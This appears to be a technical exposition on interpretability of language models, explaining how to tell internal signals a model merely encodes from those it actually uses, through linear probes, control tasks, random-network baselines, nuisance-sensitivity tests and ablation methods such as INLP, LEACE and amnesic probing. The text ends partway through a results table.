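# Telling which internal signals a model uses from those that can only be read out

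## Candidate signals and what it means for one to be faithful

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers between its input and its output. Interpretability researchers study how trained models produce their behaviour, and they try to work out what these numbers represent. They can often use the numbers to predict a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement. A successful prediction shows that the model holds information about the concept, but not that it uses that information to produce its answer. If a pattern only accompanies a behaviour, editing the pattern will not change the behaviour.

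### Activations, probes and sparse features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers it computes at one layer and one token position, and in large models this list has thousands of entries. Each layer adds to the list it receives instead of replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. The components are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons, which transform the information at a single position. If we ignore some rescaling steps, the residual stream after a given layer equals the numbers that represent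 the input token plus everything the components up to that layer have written.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one number, called an output logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. Researchers often choose a logit, or the difference between two logits, as the behaviour they want to explain.

The standard tool for reading a concept out of an activation h is a linear probe. It multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant to get a score, w·h + b. To fit the probe, a researcher collects activations from inputs with known labels, such as positive and negative reviews, and adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two classes. The model's own weights stay fixed. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language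 Modeling Loss*, subtract the average activation first, and Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, also rescales each entry, but the score is still a weighted sum. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an activation extends along it.

A single layer offers thousands of such directions. Individual entries of an activation are poor units of analysis because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts, and the computation gives individual entries in the residual stream no special role. Many researchers therefore treat an activation as approximately a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by a strength that depends on the input. Under the superposition hypothesis, these directions overlap slightly, which lets a model represent far more of them than the activation has entries. A sparse autoencoder is a second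 network that learns to reconstruct activations using only a few directions at a time from a large set. It can split one layer into thousands of sparse features, which researchers then label by looking at the inputs that activate them.

Barez and colleagues note that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that many extracted features may be illusory or have no causal role in the model's behaviour. They define a feature as a structure that both predicts a concept and affects its expression. By that definition, a direction found by a sparse autoencoder or a probe is only a candidate until it has been shown to do both.

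### Four questions about a candidate

The claim that a direction carries a named concept can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the concept can be read from the activations. The second is that the readout is valid, meaning its score follows the named concept and not something correlated with it. The third is that the model uses the signal to produce a given behaviour. The fourth is that the signal comes from particular inputs and earlier components.

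A concept is readable when a probe predicts it on new inputs better than chance. Readability depends on the kind of probe, and it requires more than the presence of information. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves the second point with a small example in which an activation holds only the square of a number. The activation carries information about the number, but no readout can recover its sign.

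Validity can fail even when a probe makes no mistakes. Klein calls an attribute a nuisance when it is distinct from the target concept but may be correlated with it, and demonstrates the problem with two scores for restaurant reviews. The first score is T, which is 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it does not. The second is T + 0.5N, where N is 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it does not. The second score is 1 or 1.5 for every review that praises the service and 0 or 0.5 for every other review, so a threshold at 0.75 separates the two groups perfectly with either score. Both scores therefore have the same accuracy on labelled reviews, but only the second changes when someone rewrites the sentence about the food in a way that changes N. The next section discusses this limit of accuracy with real probes.

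A model uses a signal if changing the signal changes the model's behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, trace the distinction between decoding a signal and showing that it is used to neuroscience. Researchers there could decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but found that only some of those representations predicted how people categorised it. Language models show the same gap. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for directions that encode the larger group a thing belongs to, such as the country of a city or the biological class of an animal. They first checked whether the directions identified the correct group. They then subtracted the direction for the true group, added the direction for another, and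 counted how often the model came to prefer the new group. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the readout was correct 80% of the time and the edit succeeded 12% of the time. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%.

Sakata and colleagues kept only items that the models answered correctly, so Qwen3 14B must compute the relation somehow. The low figure is evidence against these particular directions being the main carriers of the relation, but not against the model having the knowledge.

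A clear effect from changing a component does not by itself establish what that component does. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance, meaning that changing a component changes behaviour, from causal role, the operation that the component performs. In their example from zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region makes singing break down at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs circuits downstream, so the loss of song is weak evidence that the region itself produces the song.

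*Origin tracing* works backwards from a signal to find which tokens and earlier components produced it. Its main tool is the attribution graph, which maps the influences between sparse features on one prompt. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses this kind of tracing on probe directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

### A model with three signals

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how the answers can differ. The input x is +1 or −1, equally often. The model computes three internal signals: h1 = x, h2 = x, and h3, which equals x on 90% of inputs and −x on the rest. Its output is 2·h1 + h3.

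We test readability by guessing x from each signal alone. We test use by setting one signal to zero, leaving the other two unchanged, and measuring how far the output moves. The last column counts the inputs on which the output also changes sign.

| Signal | Accuracy in reading x | Change in output when set to zero | Inputs on which the output changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 100% | 2 | 10% |
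| h2 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| h3 | 90% | 1 | 0% |

The readouts of h1 and h2 are equally accurate, and the readout of h3 is the least accurate. The output depends most on h1, then on h3, and not on h2, because the formula for the output does not contain h2. A researcher who kept only the most accurate readouts would therefore keep h2 and drop h3, even though the model uses h3. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* states the general result as a proposition that a readout can recover a variable exactly even when setting that variable to any other value leaves the model's output unchanged.

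Knowing where the three signals come from does not help here either, because they all trace back to x. They differ in what the model does with them afterwards.

A probe that reads all three signals at once can't show which ones the model uses either. Because h1 and h2 agree on every input, a probe with all its weight on h1 and a probe with all its weight on h2 would both be right every time. Yet removing the first probe's direction from the activations changes the output by 2, while removing the second's doesn't change it. Rankings by decodability and by effect on the output also differ in real models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks the same sparse features once by their alignment with a probe and once by how strongly they affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Perturbing features that stood out only in the probe's ranking changed the probe's score but not the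 model's behaviour.

### Faithful to what?

From here on, a *faithful signal* is a valid readout of its concept that the model also uses for the behaviour in question. A model can use a signal for one behaviour but not for another. In the three-signal model, h3 is used if the behaviour is the size of the output, since zeroing it moves the output by 1. It is not used if the behaviour is only the output's sign, where positive means "yes" and negative means "no". Zeroing h3 never changes that answer, because h1 contributes twice as much and always determines the sign. The flip rate, which is the share of inputs on which an intervention changes the answer, is zero for h3 and 10% for h1.

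The result also depends on the intervention. None of the three signals is ever zero on a real input, so setting one to zero puts the model in a state it never otherwise reaches. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution (an assignment of credit for an output) as faithful only with respect to a stated model, family of interventions and tolerance for error. The interventions must also be of a kind that the model's training covered.

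Research on explanations uses "faithful" in a related sense. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three established measures of this property can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of the measures apply to explanations that pick out a few words as the reason for a prediction. *Sufficiency* is how much the model's score drops when it sees only those words, and a small drop is good. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the score drops when those words are deleted, and a large drop is good.

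Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different explanations. Suppose a model gives a review 0.8 if it contains "superb" or "excellent", and a further 0.1 if it contains "again", so a review with all three words scores 0.9. The explanation "superb" does well on sufficiency because that word alone still yields 0.8, but it fails on comprehensiveness because deleting it has no effect while "excellent" remains. The explanation "again" yields only 0.1 alone, but it does better on comprehensiveness because deleting it lowers the score to 0.8. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness does not settle such choices, and that evaluators have to justify them from the setting where the explanation will be used.

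In other work, "faithful" describes text. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) counts an answer as faithful if a given reference supports its claims, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers confuse faithfulness to the user's input with the faithfulness of written reasoning steps to the model's actual decision process. Neither sense applies to internal signals. A faithful signal also need not be true of the world. If a model wrongly places a city in Italy and answers questions accordingly, a signal that can be read out as "Italy" and drives those answers is faithful. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly argues that two scientific models can match a phenomenon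 in all their outputs even though only one shares its structure, so an accurate description of a model may describe nothing outside it.

### The philosophical root: Harding's three criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science had long asked when an inner state represents something rather than merely varying with it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turned their answers into tests for neural networks. It proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input when the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property.

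*Information* is the easiest to test, since it requires only a probe that succeeds on new inputs. For *use*, Harding asks for an intervention that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged. The model's performance must then degrade in the expected way. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an intervention on grammatical number leaves the two at 50% each, the model was using number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the intervention changed something other than number.

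The *misrepresentation* criterion is meant to explain errors. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher who suspects that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher edits the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, holds other properties steady, and checks whether the model now finds the sentence more acceptable. In the three-signal model, h3 meets all three criteria if the task rewards outputs that have the same sign as x and a large magnitude. It carries information and affects the output, and on the 10% of inputs where it has the wrong value, correcting it moves the output from 1 to 3 (or from −1 to −3). The second signal, h2, meets only the first criterion.

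Harding's information and use criteria correspond directly to the questions of whether a signal can be read out and whether the model uses it. The requirement that other properties stay unchanged partly serves as a validity check, since it guards against crediting one property with the effect of another. The criteria do not require an account of how earlier layers produced the signal, so its origin is a separate question. Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

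Later philosophers have kept the first two conditions, information and use, but disputed the third, misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adapts information and use to the question of whether language models have beliefs, and finds misrepresentation redundant for that purpose. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which a general account of representation should avoid. That may be right for an account of what representation is, but a task-relative definition is hard to do without when a researcher wants to know why a model gave a particular answer, because h3 affects the size of the output but never its sign.

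## What a probe's accuracy shows and what it leaves open

Researchers fit a probe's weights on part of the labelled activations and test it on the rest. When data are scarce, they often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, test on each part in turn after fitting on the other four, and average the five results. Many repeat this at every layer and report the best layer.

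A probe's accuracy depends on how common each class is and on the classification threshold. Many studies therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A test set shows whether a probe has only memorised its training examples, but not whether it relies on a shortcut that works equally well on the training and test data. If all the positive texts come from one website, for example, a probe that recognises the website will pass the test without detecting the concept.

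### Probe capacity and control tasks

Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to build a large catalogue of the information present in model activations. Many of these probes were small neural networks, which can combine the entries of an activation in more complicated ways than a weighted sum can. A flexible probe may compute a concept itself from simpler information in the activation, in which case its accuracy shows little about what the model has computed.

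A model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello illustrates the difference. Nonlinear probes could recover each square's state (empty, black or white) from the model's activations, but researchers could not get linear probes to do so. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes succeed if the labels are "empty", "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. A nonlinear probe can compute a piece's colour by combining whether it is "mine" or "theirs" with whose turn it is.

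Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they randomly gave each distinct word one of the 45 tags and kept that tag for every occurrence. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

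Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but it also learned most of the random ones, so its small advantage may come from memorisation. Shrinking the network barely reduced its accuracy and made it more selective. Dropout, the most popular method at the time for restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

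The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps it memorise their tags.

Some researchers dispute that the control task is a fair comparison. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that it removes the ambiguity of real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one random tag. They also object to penalising a probe for memorising, since memorising is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The activations encode which word they belong to, and the word determines the random label,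 so the activations also contribute to that success. The paper's prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this gap, known as selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although other tests pointed the opposite way.

A control task is more informative when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run makes that run succeed. Copying states from early in the reasoning works more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between the states and success. All 50 probes at the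 main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore cannot fully explain the probes' performance, though some other attribute correlated with success still could.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another baseline keeps the probe and replaces the model with a copy that has random weights. If the probe does equally well on the copy, its accuracy is no evidence that the model learned the concept in training.

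Probes can score well even on untrained networks. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) reports that an untrained sentence encoder did very well on tests of linguistic properties. The encoder took word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) from an earlier trained system, and its random layer added some information about word order. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that an untrained recurrent network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model on part-of-speech tagging and within 8 on a harder grammatical task.

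Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probes were memorising combinations of neighbouring words and the tags that went with them. Two results support this. When they cut the probes' training data to 1%, probes on the untrained network became less accurate than probes on any trained model, and less accurate even than giving each word its most frequent tag. Probes also identified neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained network than from any trained model.

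*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found responses to human emotions because it did not correct for the number of places searched. The proposed test trains the same kind of probe on B randomised copies of the model and counts how many of these probes do at least as well as the probe on the trained model. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by B + 1. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

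The test weakens some familiar results. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

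A layer that fails the test may still hold the information, because much of it can pass from the word embeddings through random layers. The test measures what the trained layers add, which in some cases is a lot. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched individual entries of the activations for readable concepts and found an average score of 0.801 in the trained Qwen 3.5-4B, compared with 0.608 in a random copy. It attributes the part of the random score above 0.5 to similarities between the input embeddings.

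### Why the presence of information is not enough

A mathematical argument explains why random networks do so well. Let S be a sentence, R the activations a model computes from it, and T the label a probe should predict. The mutual information between T and R is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. Because the model computes R from S alone, the data-processing inequality applies:

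I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

Computation can discard information about the label but cannot create any. The activations therefore hold no information about the label that the input lacks.

Pimentel and colleagues also make the mild assumption that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. One could then, in principle, reconstruct the sentence from its activations, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two quantities are equal. This applies to any network that keeps its inputs distinct, even an untrained one. If containing information were enough to count as representing it, every such network would represent everything its input determines, and running a probe would be unnecessary.

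An imperfect probe underestimates the information in the activations, so Pimentel and colleagues also recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex it is. Hewitt and Liang prefer a selective probe because they are concerned with how much work the probe has to do to extract the information, while Pimentel and colleagues are concerned with how much information there is.

For someone studying a model, it matters how much work it takes to extract information. The pixels in a photo of a review contain everything needed to tell whether the review is positive, but no weighted sum of pixel values would reveal it. A language model can lose some of the original information and still make the sentiment much easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a rigorous definition of *ease of extraction*.

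Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show why a probe's results need a baseline. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same embedding in every sentence. BERT's activations also determine the word, so they can't contain less information than its fastText embedding. Yet for parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages and slightly lower in the other six. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the difficulty of learning from limited data. On grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language, by at most 12%.

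*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises two attempts to measure how easily a concept can be extracted. Voita and Titov use description length, which counts a concept as easier to extract if a simpler probe or fewer training examples are enough to predict it well. The other measure, V-information, is how much the activations add beyond a baseline for a specified family of predictors, such as linear ones. Both measure ease of extraction better than final accuracy does, but neither establishes that the score reflects the concept named in the label.

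### Klein's test of equally accurate probes

The restaurant-review counterexample works for any weight α between 0 and 1 on the nuisance N. The scores s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN both have an AUROC of 1 for the target T, but changing N alone changes only s₂.

Klein measured how far real probes behave like s₂. Klein used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and averaged the activations over the tokens of each text at seven depths. For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 standard probes by three methods: the difference between class averages, logistic regression and partial least squares. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training examples.

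Klein then needed pairs of texts that differed only in the nuisance. People had already written such edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography. Two language models checked every pair, and the main results use only pairs that both accepted. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score after the edit, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. At 100%, changing the nuisance moves the score as far, on average, as changing the target class.

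| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity of equally accurate probes (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 54–83% |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation, such as "not" | 3–12% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | First-person words, such as "I" | 11–22% |

The last column includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the most accurate probe, within a margin of 0.01. For some of them, rewriting the sentence about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the other class. On Gemma, the shift for restaurant reviews ranged from 25% to 63%. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, moved scores by a median of only 1% to 6%.

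More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to nuisance features. Among competitive probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −.61 to +.38. Both extremes come from Gemma, where more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to food on restaurant reviews but more sensitive to gender on biographies. Checking that a probe responds to its target does not identify the less sensitive probes either, because all the near-best service probes responded fully when an edit changed the opinion of the service, regardless of their sensitivity to food.

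In ordinary Amazon reviews, negations are more common when the opinion is negative, but first-person words are about equally common in positive and negative reviews. When the training data in the two Amazon settings linked negations and first-person words equally strongly to sentiment, probes still relied on first-person words at least as much as on negations. The reliance therefore came from the sample used to train the probe, not from a natural association between these words and sentiment.

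Removing the correlation from the training data mostly removed the effect. On the biographies and both Amazon settings, the average shift fell to at most 8% of the class gap in either direction. The effect shrank less on restaurant reviews, partly because the directions for food and service overlap strongly in these models (cosine .65 to .83, where 1 means identical), so a probe for one partly measures the other. For Qwen, the average shifts of near-best probes on these reviews still ranged from 2% to 28%, and individual reviews often moved further in either direction.

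When balanced training data are not available, a researcher can choose among probes more carefully. Klein ranked them by their AUROC on validation examples where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. This ranking requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. It lowered sensitivity by 2 to 15 percentage points wherever the usual choice had been sensitive, and reduced AUROC by at most .012 on average. Adding probes with the nuisance direction already removed worked even better. On restaurant reviews with Qwen, the sensitivity of the selected probe fell from 69% to 34%.

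Each setting tests only one nuisance attribute, so a probe that passes these checks may still track another that nobody tested. The edits are also imperfect. Two other language models flagged between 12% and 22% of the accepted negation edits for changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or for breaking the text. The study covers linear probes on two mid-sized models, not nonlinear probes or sparse features. It also changes only the input text, so it tests whether a readout is valid but not whether the model uses the signal.

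### Format, source and wording

The nuisance and the target sometimes disagreed in Klein's data, which made it possible to tell them apart, but in other studies they never disagree. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive reasoning (applying rules), inductive reasoning (generalising from observations) and abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation). As is common, the questions for each type came from a different benchmark. The probe was 100% accurate at layer 32, but so was a probe trained to name the benchmark. When Sahoo and colleagues used regression to subtract the effects of benchmark, number of answer options and response length from the activations, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

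The experiment by Sahoo and colleagues shows that this kind of dataset cannot distinguish separation by task format from separation by reasoning type. The benchmark and the reasoning type coincide in every example, so subtracting one also subtracts the other, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent reasoning types. The data therefore do not establish their conclusion that task format explains the entire separation.

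Distinguishing format from concept requires examples in which the two disagree. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such examples for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train probes for it to separate benchmark questions from real user requests. Devbunova had a language model rewrite user requests in benchmark format, and used the opening turns of a dialogue benchmark as casually worded test prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

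| Probe's training data | Tests in benchmark format | Tests in casual format | User requests in casual format | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output tracked the prompt's format almost perfectly, and a formal tone without the benchmark layout had practically no effect on it. Training the probe on all four kinds of prompt seems to fix this, but the casual tests all come from one dataset, so the retrained probe may have learned to recognise that dataset.

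A probe's direction can depend strongly on the wording of the prompts used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Each pair gives a direction, which is the difference between the average activations under the two presentations. Two directions built from the same pair with different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs had an average of 0.37.

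The choice of pair also changed the conclusion about model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between size and measured evaluation awareness was +0.94 with one pair and −0.82 with another that differed only in how it presented ordinary use. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Noël estimates that a defensible comparison of models needs about nine wordings, rather than the one used in current practice.

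Noël also found that a classifier that only counted words, without using any model activations, could separate the test prompts behind these scores with an AUROC of 0.993. As a control, Noël built directions with a published method but randomly reversed the contrast in each pair of prompts, so the directions had no consistent link to testing. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Noël concludes only that this measurement cannot show that models represent being tested, not that they fail to represent it.

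Some random controls are easier to beat than others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares its probe with directions drawn at random from the whole activation space. Its test data contrasts real user conversations with benchmark questions, so a direction that tracked only benchmark format could also beat that control.

### Many directions can be equally accurate

Even a probe that reads the right concept need not have found a unique direction for it. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a direction that separates true answers from false ones without using labels. The method runs a model on each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and uses the candidate direction to assign each version a probability of being true. It then adjusts the direction to minimise

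min(p₀, p₁)² + (p₀ + p₁ − 1)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the two probabilities. The first term favours directions that confidently reject one of the answers, and the second favours probabilities that add up to 1.

Later experiments ran CCS 20 times on the same activations, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, removing the original direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Random directions averaged 75% on some easy datasets when the experimenter could swap "true" and "false" for any direction that scored below 50%. But removing one direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, reduced accuracy to about 50%.

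The signals h1 and h2 from the three-signal model show how both results can hold. Both signals equal x, and their directions are orthogonal, so removing h1 leaves h2 intact. The difference between the class averages for these two signals points equally along h1 and h2. Removing that direction leaves only h1 − h2, which is always zero.

Any of the 20 directions may be good enough for someone who only wants to sort true statements from false ones. But a researcher cannot tell from their accuracy which, if any, the model relies on when it answers. To find that out, the researcher has to change the activations and watch the output.

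## Removing a signal to see whether behaviour changes

Ablation removes a signal from the activations and lets the model continue its computation. If the model relies on the signal, its behaviour should change in the way the label predicts. For a single direction, the removal takes one line of algebra. If w is a probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h' = h − w(w·h).

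The formula subtracts the activation's component along w. For h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), w·h is 2, so h' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The score along w is then 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. It is zero for every other input too, so the probe can no longer distinguish between inputs.

This guarantee covers only that one probe. In the three-signal model, removing h1 leaves h2, from which x can still be read perfectly. The edit also affects any concept whose direction overlaps with w. If another direction has cosine c with w, its score falls by c(w·h). Klein's directions for food and service overlap strongly, so removing one would also considerably change the score for the other.

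### Removing everything a linear probe can find

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, repeats the projection. It trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It stops when a new classifier does little better than always guessing the most common class. Another kind of classifier, or the same kind on other data, might still detect the concept. Each round removes one direction per class, so removing a concept with dozens of classes can take out hundreds of directions.

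Mean projection needs only one round. For each class, it computes the difference between the average activation of that class and the average of all other examples. It then projects out all these differences together, which makes the class averages equal. LEACE, by Belrose and colleagues, also makes the averages equal, but with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. They prove that no linear predictor can then achieve a lower standard training loss than a constant guess. This result holds exactly for the data used to compute the edit and approximately for new data.

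None of the three methods is designed to remove information that only a nonlinear readout can recover. Suppose two entries of an activation are each +1 or −1, and the concept is whether they agree. The average activation is (0, 0) both when they agree and when they differ. Mean projection and LEACE therefore remove nothing, and a later layer can still compare the two entries.

INLP, mean projection and LEACE differ greatly in how much else they remove. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, measured this in BERT, whose activations have 768 entries. They removed a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, which has 41 classes, at positions where the word itself was hidden. INLP used 738 directions, and the other two methods used 41 each. The activations originally varied in 760 independent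 directions, of which INLP eliminated 425, mean projection 33 and LEACE 32. The average cosine between the original and the edited activation was 0.50 for INLP, 0.81 for mean projection and 0.89 for LEACE.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether BERT uses six linguistic properties when it predicts words. They removed the properties, one at a time, from the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction layer, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

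Two controls help to interpret a drop in accuracy. One removes the same number of random directions, to show how much damage any removal of that size would do. The other restores the label by attaching a short list of numbers for the correct label to each edited activation and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the loss.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (always guessing the most common class) | Word prediction after removal | After random removal | With label given back |
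|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information harmed word prediction far more than removing random directions, which suggests that BERT uses this information to predict words. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is weaker, because removing random directions did almost as much harm and supplying the labels again restored accuracy only to 73.8%. Phrase boundaries were easy to read out, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used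 this information.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much the removal mattered (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.871). With only six points, significance at the 5% level requires a rank correlation of about 0.89, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence by itself. Phrase boundaries are a more convincing example of a readable property that the output layer does not need. However, when the experimenters hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered prediction accuracy slightly, by 0.8 percentage points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions.

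Giving the label back is a lenient control because the retrained output layer can use the label as a new clue, whether or not the original model relied on it. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when they had removed nothing. A full recovery should therefore reach about 97% or 98%, not 94%.

### What more precise removal changed

In June 2025, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment for the first three properties, using all three removal methods. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal and, in brackets, its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

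| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

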